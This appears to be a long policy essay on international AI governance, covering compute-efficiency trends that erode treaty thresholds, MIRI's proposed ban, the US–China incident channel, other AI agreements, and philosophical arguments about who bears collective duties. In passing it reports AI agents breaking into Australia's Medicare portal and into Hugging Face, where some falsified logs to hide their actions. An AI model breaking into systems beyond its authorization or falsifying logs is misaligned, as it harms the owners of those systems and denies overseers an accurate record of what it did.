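| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until tenfold | Years until thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 3.9 |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed by language models had halved about every eight months. Their margin of error ran from 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a reduction of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Their data ended in 2023, so sixfold is a reasonable figure if progress has sped up since then. Progress is also uneven. They estimate that one invention, the *transformer* design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about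 sevenfold.

The coalition could respond by lowering its limits, but there is a limit to how low it could go. To offset a tenfold fall, it would have to cut its monitoring threshold from 16 H100s to fewer than two, and inspectors would be looking for machines that fit under a desk. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

The paper proposes to stop the erosion by restricting research. The draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, by the paper's estimate, so monitoring them may be feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new idea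 may need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The United States has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, but its Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

The same erosion limits what a partial agreement could achieve. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without making others stop, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have usually trailed the best closed ones by about a year or less. If countries signed a treaty only after a dangerous ability appeared, that ability might therefore be available to everyone within months.

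### Would a treaty be enough?

MIRI thinks the nuclear model would work for AI, provided that governments understand the danger and act while training still needs large, visible hardware. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that no government would knowingly race towards its own death. North Korea broke the nuclear rules but hasn't used its bombs, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war.

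North Korea is also evidence against the nuclear model, because it did build the bomb, and MIRI fears the building of superintelligence itself. Four countries outside the NPT now have nuclear weapons, and most people still count the treaty as a success. Scher and colleagues say that even one superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so their treaty would have to work much better than the NPT, on which it is modeled.

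The argument also depends heavily on what leaders believe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the odds at 90 to 10 or better. A treaty for leaders who think like that would need strong inspections and penalties, because fear alone wouldn't make them comply.

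People have doubted for eighty years that inspections are enough. The State Department report behind the Baruch Plan concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on policing national nuclear programmes, and proposed international ownership instead. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think a similar *international monopoly* on advanced AI is worth reconsidering. If a single body held most of the chips, nobody would need to examine what each country was training. The great powers could put the body's data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any of them could destroy the centres if another seized control. But the monopoly would concentrate power in a way that has few precedents, and the nuclear proposal failed.

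Bostrom's argument about pathogens would apply to AI too if a small group could one day train a dangerous model on ordinary computers. A treaty among sovereign states would then probably not be enough. A world government might not be enough either, unless it watched people's computers as closely as Bostrom's Panopticon watches their movements.

Much of this dispute is therefore about how long training will continue to require thousands of chips. A treaty seems technically able to control training on that scale, but nobody has shown how any authority could control training that takes only a few chips. The weakest part of MIRI's case is the claim that a ban on research could keep the requirement that high for decades.

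### The case against strict limits

Some critics think a cap on AI could make matters worse. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that if AI favours the largest developer, the leader may pull so far ahead that its rivals give up, and it can then be careful. A cap would hold back the leader while the others caught up, leaving many developers just short of a breakthrough and each tempted to cheat. This is plausible if the leader gets too far ahead to catch. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, when the lead was smaller, a follower who was losing had more reason to keep racing.

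Others would rather build defences than restrict the technology. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has called for "defensive acceleration", or heavy investment in technologies that protect people. Barnett and Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, reply in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to use than to stop. They are probably right about pathogens. In computer security, defence might eventually win, but Scher and colleagues expect a dangerous period first.

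For anyone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, the ban's drawbacks are enough to reject it. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It would also create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom, but this argument is good only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon.

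Choosing when to act is also hard. Governments that act early may set the limits in the wrong place because they don't yet know where the danger lies, but if they wait, the chips will have spread and the companies will have more to lose. Barnett and Scher suggest first building an "Off Switch", meaning the registers, inspections and legal powers that would let governments halt AI development if they decided to. This would be less disruptive than halting now, and somebody unsure about the danger could reasonably support it. A government confident of winning the race would still have a motive to refuse, because the switch would also let others stop it.

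## What have governments agreed on AI?

Governments have agreed on a channel for reporting accidents, a human rights convention, a scientific panel, a yearly conference and some principles for military use of AI. None has taken the larger step of accepting an international cap on training compute or letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

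On 25 September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) It also announced a channel through which the two governments would tell each other about AI incidents. Both promises came in a fact sheet, not a treaty. They commit the two countries to talking, but not to slowing AI development or admitting inspectors, and the White House named nobody to check that either side reports the incidents it should.

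Under the fact sheet, another exchange was due by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated the channel, said in a speech that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to his prepared text, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

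Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of the dialogue, because the public accounts from Bessent, Trump and Chinese state media describe what the two presidents said to each other. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", although in September he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the guardrails a new move for him, but reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

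Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control.

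Even a written promise of human involvement might not keep humans in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the United States and China define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer with four seconds to approve a target, for example, would be involved in the decision but have little control over it. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on a narrower and clearer principle, that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

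### Which incidents would trigger a notice?

Neither the United States nor China has published a threshold for when an AI incident would require notifying the other. The United States first proposed notices for incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), and in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

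Experts interviewed by VOA differed on which AI incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

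The choice of rule affects which incidents governments must report. If an American agent broke into a Chinese health portal as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's, and did as little damage, Triolo's threshold would require a notice, but Chan's probably would not. In another incident in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Since the target was not Chinese, a rule based on where the harm falls might not have required Washington to tell Beijing, although Beijing would have learned a lot about the danger from the incident.

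A government can also only report what it knows. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. The American standards for this were still in preparation on 12 November, when a Pentagon official updated Trump's AI advisers on them, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. A hotline between governments would not have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach any sooner.

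### A convention on human rights

The first treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the European Union, Israel and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China took no part in drafting it.

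Signing a treaty mostly signals intent, and a state takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it did not get them in its first year. The United States signed under Biden, but Trump is unlikely to ratify it, since he told the UN in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

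Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks and give people who are harmed a way to complain. For private companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or deal with the risks by other means. The convention leaves out national defence, doesn't oblige states to apply it to national security work, and exempts most research on systems not yet in use. A large training run could therefore fall outside it. Each country sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the members, which cannot punish anyone.

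The convention is therefore binding, but it is not closely related to Harari's worry. It protects people if a government's software wrongly denies them a benefit, but it does little about two governments racing each other to superintelligence.

### The UN's panel and its conference

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that any member state can draw on. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. Their main task is to write a yearly summary report. The founding resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can warn governments of a growing danger but can't tell them how to respond.

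A panel like this could still narrow the disagreements about risk that can start a race, by providing shared evidence, but only if the governments in the race trust it. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chaired the panel, told the Security Council in September that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Xi used much the same language at the White House the next day, which may signal agreement or may just be a safe phrase.

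The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference for all UN members, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarize the discussion, but their summary does not bind any state.

In July 2026 China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Argentina made much the same complaint about the NPT, and any AI treaty that restricts who can buy chips will face it too.

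### Principles for armies

In February 2026 more than 80 states attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 endorsed its declaration. According to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which cites Reuters, the declaration calls on states to keep humans responsible for AI-powered weapons, maintain clear chains of command and be open about oversight where possible. It is not legally binding and does not provide for inspectors. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine endorsed it, while the United States and China declined.

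Officials at the summit described their dilemma almost exactly as Harari does: a country that restrains itself might fall behind rivals that don't. This concern put governments off even a non-binding text. Support has also shrunk. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a similar statement in The Hague in 2023. A second statement, in Seoul in 2024, had about as many supporters, but China was no longer among them.

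Talks on *autonomous weapons*, which choose and attack targets without a further human decision, aim for a stronger agreement. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. After a week of negotiation in Geneva, the parties agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, the Associated Press reported. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. According to the American magazine Mother Jones, nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, while the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them.

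The new mandate is therefore weak, but it leaves open the possibility of a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it less favourably. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had only agreed to talk for a fourteenth year. Meanwhile, Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine already have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack.

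### How one state can block the rest

The parties to the 1980 convention decide by *consensus*, which means that a proposal passes only if nobody objects, so 127 supporters can't overrule one opponent. Suppose each of the 128 parties had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The proposal would then have only about a 28 percent chance of passing (0.99¹²⁸). Real governments influence one another, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a widely supported rule can fail. Drafters also remove wording they expect a state to object to, so the final text drifts towards what the least willing government will accept.

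Countries can agree to ban a weapon even when any one of them can block the decision. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before armies had started using them. Few armies thought they needed such lasers, but several very much want autonomous drones.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention. Most of the world's states banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997, after negotiations under the convention had disappointed them, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Replacing the consensus rule would remove the veto held by the countries building most of the autonomous weapons. A binding treaty would then be much easier to write, but those countries would probably not join it.

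Two days after Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, the United States was among the countries that had refused binding rules in Geneva. These positions don't strictly contradict each other. A government can intend to keep humans in charge without wanting a treaty that requires it, and an agreement about "major" actions may not cover small drones.

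### Breadth, force and the leading powers

| Arrangement | Who takes part | United States and China | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two states | Both | No | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly European states, with a few others | The US has only signed; China is absent | Yes, once in force, for states that ratify | National bodies and a conference of members |
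| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Both can take part, but the US opposed the panel's appointment | No | Nobody |
| Military AI declaration of 2026 | 35 states | Neither | No | Nobody |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 parties | Both | No rules on these weapons yet | Nobody yet |

None of these arrangements combines broad membership, binding force and the participation of both leading AI powers. Many states, including both powers, endorsed the 2023 statement in The Hague, but it has no legal force. The Council of Europe convention binds states that ratify it, but China is not part of it and, in practice, neither is the United States. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern, since states readily sign texts that require little of them.

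Five cases over a few years can't show that the combination is impossible. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and two of the five nuclear-weapon states stayed out until 1992. Wide participation also matters less at first for AI than for pathogens, because so few companies can train the most capable models. A binding agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the race, though perhaps only for the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect the next competitor to need to catch up. Much therefore depends on whether the two governments can turn the channel between them into something stronger.

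### A first hotline, or close to the limit?

Optimists compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages. The two governments set up a direct teletype link in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. A closer precedent is their 1971 promise to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident that might look like an attack. They signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972.

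Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. Bessent said in a speech that the two countries' leaders had met more often this year than in any previous year (summarised in Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

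The hotline probably didn't cause the treaties, so it is a weaker precedent than it seems. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and that fear helps explain both the hotline and the test ban. Nothing AI has done so far has frightened Washington and Beijing as much. Governments can also keep talking during an arms race. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold in the two decades after the hotline opened.

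Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic. He said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit. Consistent with his view, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect such curbs to strain the détente further.

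A hotline is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Another problem is that an honest report of an AI accident may reveal how capable the system was, which would help a rival. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with weapons inspections, although a government that writes its own report can at least choose what to leave out.

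So far the evidence fits McGuire's reading better, since two months of diplomacy produced no published threshold and no written limit. But he was describing the current relationship, and a serious accident could change what the two sides can agree on. They could also take some steps that require little of either side. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The BWC already forbids making such weapons by any means, so the ban should be easy to accept, though verification would be much harder, as it has been for the BWC. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least settle which incidents they have promised to report.

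## Who is "we"?

Harari told his audience at Davos that "hopefully, nations could agree on global rules" for dangerous technologies, but this didn't require anyone in the hall to act. If there are still no such rules in 2035, the Belgian government can truthfully say that it was always ready to sign, and the head of an AI company can truthfully say that treaties are a matter for governments.

The objection to sentences like Harari's is that a duty needs a *duty-bearer*, an identifiable person or body that can do what the duty requires. "Humanity" has no government, budget or address, and "nations" doesn't distinguish the United States from Tuvalu. Assigning a task to humanity therefore gives nobody in particular a duty. If the task is still undone decades later, nobody in particular is to blame, even if people agreed all along that it should be done.

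Sam Altman of OpenAI used the same kind of "we" in July 2026, after agents built with his company's models had broken into Hugging Face. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he told a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If "we" meant OpenAI, he could give the order himself. If it meant all the leading AI companies, they would have to agree, and competition law might forbid that. If it meant the world, he couldn't decide for eight billion people. But he also said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, so he wasn't using the word to avoid acting.

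Harari's critics have mostly made a related complaint. In *21 lessons in ugly elitism*, a review of Harari's book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* for the British magazine spiked, Lewis objects to his "unwillingness to spell out the consequences of his observations" and writes that he "offers no solutions". Lewis proposes that sovereign democratic states make agreements freely with each other. This is close to Harari's own solution, is no clearer about who should sign what, and would leave out China.

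An article in the American journal New Politics accuses Harari of deferring to the rich. One of its examples is his remark that "we can only hope" Facebook will adopt a better tax policy and still remain profitable. Harari does name a company that could change its policy whenever it liked, but he only hopes it will, when he could have said it has a duty to.

The question in this section's heading comes from *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of writing on existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that "if we steer humanity to a place of safety", there will be time to think about what to do next. Cremer and Kemp reply, "but who is 'we'?" They want to know who gets to choose the destination, which is a somewhat different question from who has to steer.

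### Rights without duty-bearers

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has worked out the objection most fully, though she was writing about human rights and global poverty. In *Agents of Justice*, she complains that accounts of global justice concentrate on what everyone should enjoy and neglect who is obliged to do what to secure it.

O'Neill's argument depends on a difference between two kinds of right. Everyone has a duty not to torture, so if a policeman tortures a prisoner, the prisoner knows who wronged him. The right to food is different because no single person can feed every hungry child. Until an institution divides up the work, a starving child can't point to anyone who has broken a duty to her, and O'Neill doubts that such a right is much more than an aspiration.

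Rules on dangerous technologies divide in the same way. "Humanity must not release an engineered pathogen" is clear, because it means that each person must not. Inspecting laboratories, paying for the inspectors and deciding whether a state has cheated are more like feeding the hungry, since they don't get done unless somebody in particular has the job. The objection is therefore weak against a simple ban, but strong against calls for inspection and enforcement that don't say who will do the work. Harari's argument needs both the ban and the means of enforcing it. Even a simple ban is more complicated between rivals, since a government in a stag hunt can say that it will hold back as soon as its rival does.

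O'Neill also asks who could share out the duties. She distinguishes primary agents of justice, which can decide how to put principles into practice and assign tasks to others, from secondary agents, which mainly comply. In *Global justice*, O'Neill (2004) argues that giving the job to states or "the international community" achieves little unless they are powerful enough to do it, and that many respected theories treat states as the primary agents without sufficient argument. Her point applies better to AI than to nuclear weapons. A handful of companies can train the most capable models and most governments cannot, so a list of duty-bearers limited to states would leave out the people who know most about what is happening.

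*Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* argues against O'Neill that people need more than an identified duty-bearer before they can really claim a right. Dryzek and Tanasoca (2021), in *Agents of Justice*, call her account incomplete because it overlooks the obstacles agents face when they try to apply abstract principles. Harari's remark about Facebook supports both criticisms, and so does the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the Security Council. Everybody knows the Council is responsible for responding, but two members with vetoes have already opposed the referral.

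### Can a crowd be to blame?

Even if humanity is not an organised body, people may still be at fault when it fails to act. In a 1970 article, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, the American philosopher Virginia Held imagined strangers on a subway train who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop him, and any reasonable person would see that they should. Held argued that the strangers share responsibility for doing nothing, although they have no leader and have never met.

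Held treated cases differently when the right action isn't obvious. If passers-by argue about how to free a man from a collapsed building until he dies, it may be unfair to blame them for not using one particular method. But she thought they could still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose one. The danger from AI is more like the collapsed building than the subway case, since serious people disagree about whether to cap training, build defences or keep a technical lead. The comparison is also generous to the objection's opponents, because a few passers-by can talk to each other in a way that eight billion people can't.

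Bill Wringe, a philosopher at Bilkent University, argues that humanity as a whole can have obligations. His 2010 article *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* answers the argument that only agents have obligations and humanity is not an agent. Wringe distinguishes between who has an obligation and who it addresses. An obligation has to guide somebody's decisions, so it must address people who can make decisions, but it can still belong to a larger group that cannot. A note in a shared flat that reads "This kitchen must be clean by Friday" is a rough analogy. The household has to keep the kitchen clean, but the note addresses the individual flatmates.

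If Wringe is right, "humanity must cooperate" is meaningful and may be true. Its weakness is that each reader has to work out her own part. An engineer, a senator and a farmer who read that humanity must cooperate on AI will reach very different answers, if they reach any.

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins accepts that only organised groups can have a duty to do what only a group can do. But she argues that individuals can have a duty to take steps towards forming such a group, which then takes on the larger duty. On her account, if a beam is too heavy for one person, no single passer-by has a duty to lift it, but each may have a duty to call out to the others, or to answer a call, provided that this has a reasonable chance of helping and doesn't demand too much of them.

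This seems the best answer to the objection, because an identifiable person can fail to call a meeting or answer an invitation. It is also a fairly small duty, which a government could meet by sending a diplomat to Geneva every year, as governments have done for thirteen years in the talks on autonomous weapons.

In a 2001 article on states and "quasi-states", the international relations scholar Toni Erskine argued that an institution can be a moral agent, and so have duties, if it can deliberate and decide, keeps its identity as its members change, and sees itself as a unit. Most states qualify, but the "international community" doesn't, because it has no settled way of deciding anything. Some states have seats at the UN but can barely govern their territory, and Erskine warned against blaming them for failing at tasks they could never have carried out. On her account, we can say that the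 United States or China has a duty, and not only that its president does.

The objection is therefore too strong as a claim about morality, since people and states can be at fault for never organising. It is much harder to answer as a complaint about public appeals, because a listener who accepts everything Held and Collins say still needs somebody to tell her what to do.

### Five questions to ask of an appeal

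Any proposal for common rules should eventually specify who must act, what they must do and by when, who checks that they have done it, and what happens if they don't. The best-known recent appeals on AI specify few of these things.

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement, printed in TIME, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025, more than 300 prominent people, including Harari, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A *red line* here is something AI systems must never do or people must never do with them.

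"Pacing the Frontier" is a short July 2026 letter by employees of competing AI companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gives its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and counted 1,224 signatures the day after the letter appeared. The last row of the table applies the same standard to the first three articles of the NPT.

| Text | Who must act? | What must they do? | By when? | Who checks? | What follows failure? |
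|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harari's Davos speech, 2020 | "Nations" | Agree on global rules | No date | Nobody | Disaster for everyone, but no penalty for anyone |
| AI extinction statement, 2023 | Nobody named | Make the risk a "global priority" | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| Call for AI red lines, 2025 | Governments | Agree on red lines that they have yet to choose | End of 2026 | Nobody named | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", with no details |
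| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | The US government | Support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| NPT, Articles I to III | Nuclear-weapon states, all other members, and exporters | Not spread the bomb, not acquire it, accept and require inspections | On joining, with a timetable for inspection agreements | The IAEA, in non-nuclear states | Nothing in these articles |

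The extinction statement does not specify who should do the "mitigating". Three of its signatories ran companies that could have made commitments the same day.

The call for red lines is much better because it puts the duty on governments and gives them a deadline. But the organisers say they don't endorse any specific red lines, and their examples range from letting AI launch nuclear weapons to letting it pass as a human. Inside Telecom quotes them as wanting an independent body to oversee a treaty, but the parties would still have to create that body. There are nearly 200 governments, so each can blame the others if the deadline passes. Nothing governments had agreed on AI by late November 2026 would meet the call. Harari's comment on the campaign's website is vaguer than the text he signed: "Humans must agree on clear red lines for AI".

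"Pacing the Frontier" asks a single government, the one with the most influence over the leading companies, to help develop "technical and governance tools" so that the world could slow AI development if it ever needed to. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the wording "slightly vague" and notes that it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. On Collins's account, helping to develop these tools is still a proper duty, because it is a step towards being able to act together. But the request gives no date and doesn't describe the tools, so almost any research grant would satisfy it.

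Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the letter clause by clause, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean either the break-ins of 2026 or the replacement of humanity. He would have replaced "the option to buy time" with an option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. His version is clearer about what might have to happen, but it keeps the letter's original subject, "industry, government, and society at large", even though society at large has no training runs to stop. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, came closer to saying who "we" is when he said that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with".

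The NPT does best, although Articles I to III name nobody to check that nuclear-weapon states aren't helping others to get the bomb. Any penalty has to come from the Security Council. States may also fail to perform clear duties. A new member must begin talks on an inspection agreement by the day it joins the treaty, and bring the agreement into force within 18 months of the start of talks. North Korea's agreement was due by the middle of 1987 but didn't take effect until 1992.

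It would be unfair to expect a 20-minute speech to contain what diplomats spent years negotiating. An appeal can also answer most of the questions and still fail. In a letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked that outsiders be able to verify the pause, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop. No leading company stopped. The letter named the right people, but they hadn't accepted a duty to stop and nobody made them.

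### Does the goal have to come first?

Defenders of general appeals can reply that people won't accept a share of a job until they think it is worth doing. Public argument may have to establish the goal before anyone can negotiate duties.

The NPT's history partly supports this. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, began pressing the UN in 1958 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution calling for a treaty in 1961, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. But the resolution already divided up the work. States with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them, and the others would promise not to make or acquire them. These promises roughly became Articles I and II of the treaty, so it was already fairly clear in 1961 who would have to do what.

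Ozone is a better example for the defenders. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but set no limit on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits and dates two and a half years later. The governments in Vienna had been unable to agree on controls, but they asked the UN's environment programme to continue the negotiations and aim for a conference in 1987.

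A vague goal seems to be a reasonable first step if somebody has the job of arranging the next one. Otherwise the goal can stay vague. Article VI of the NPT promises negotiations on disarmament, and that promise is as general in 2026 as it was in 1968. The AI appeals have become more specific about who should act. They named no actor in 2023, "governments" in 2025 and one government in 2026. But different groups wrote them, so this may be a coincidence, and the most recent one dropped the deadline.

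### What wide support is worth

General wording also attracts more signatures. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares two examples from 2023. Leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter proposing a pause, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. The heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement, which proposed no restrictions.

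"Pacing the Frontier" seems to reflect this lesson. Mowshowitz describes its phrase about emerging risks as "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and supports the choice because the word "stop" would have lost it a lot of signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Support therefore spanned the companies but came from a fairly small share of staff at each, though the signatories included several of their chief scientists.

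These signatures have some value, because an official who has heard that only cranks worry about AI may reconsider when OpenAI's chief scientist says he does. But the 2023 comparison doesn't show that company leaders objected to precision itself. The pause letter called on them to stop their most valuable work, while the extinction statement required nothing of them, so they may have preferred the less demanding text. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties that nearly everybody joins.

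The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 is probably the purest historical case. Its members renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", and more than 60 states eventually joined, including Germany, Italy and Japan. The pact named no judge and no penalty, and each government decided for itself what counted as self-defence. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later relied on the pact when they charged German leaders with waging aggressive war, but by then the war had killed tens of millions of people. Wide agreement on a principle may be a good foundation for punishing violators later, but this is of little use when the violation could cause an existential catastrophe.

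### When naming names ends the talks

Another defence of "we" is that a government may walk out if a draft names it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows that this danger is real. In 1997, negotiators gave nearly forty industrial countries percentage targets for their emissions from 2008 to 2012. Reviewers checked the figures, and under rules agreed later, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent. Kyoto answers all five questions better than Articles I to III of the NPT do.

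The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions targets for developing countries, including China. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the United States, the country that mattered most, never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country set its own target. Almost every country joined, but their promises added up to much less than the agreed goal required.

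The Kyoto Protocol ran into trouble more because of competition than hurt feelings. American senators objected to a burden that a rival would not carry, the same problem as in the race between countries A and B. A vaguer treaty would have spared the United States that burden but would not have cut anyone's emissions. The NPT review conference of May 2026 is a clearer case of a name causing offence, because a sentence singling out Iran was a major obstacle to agreement.

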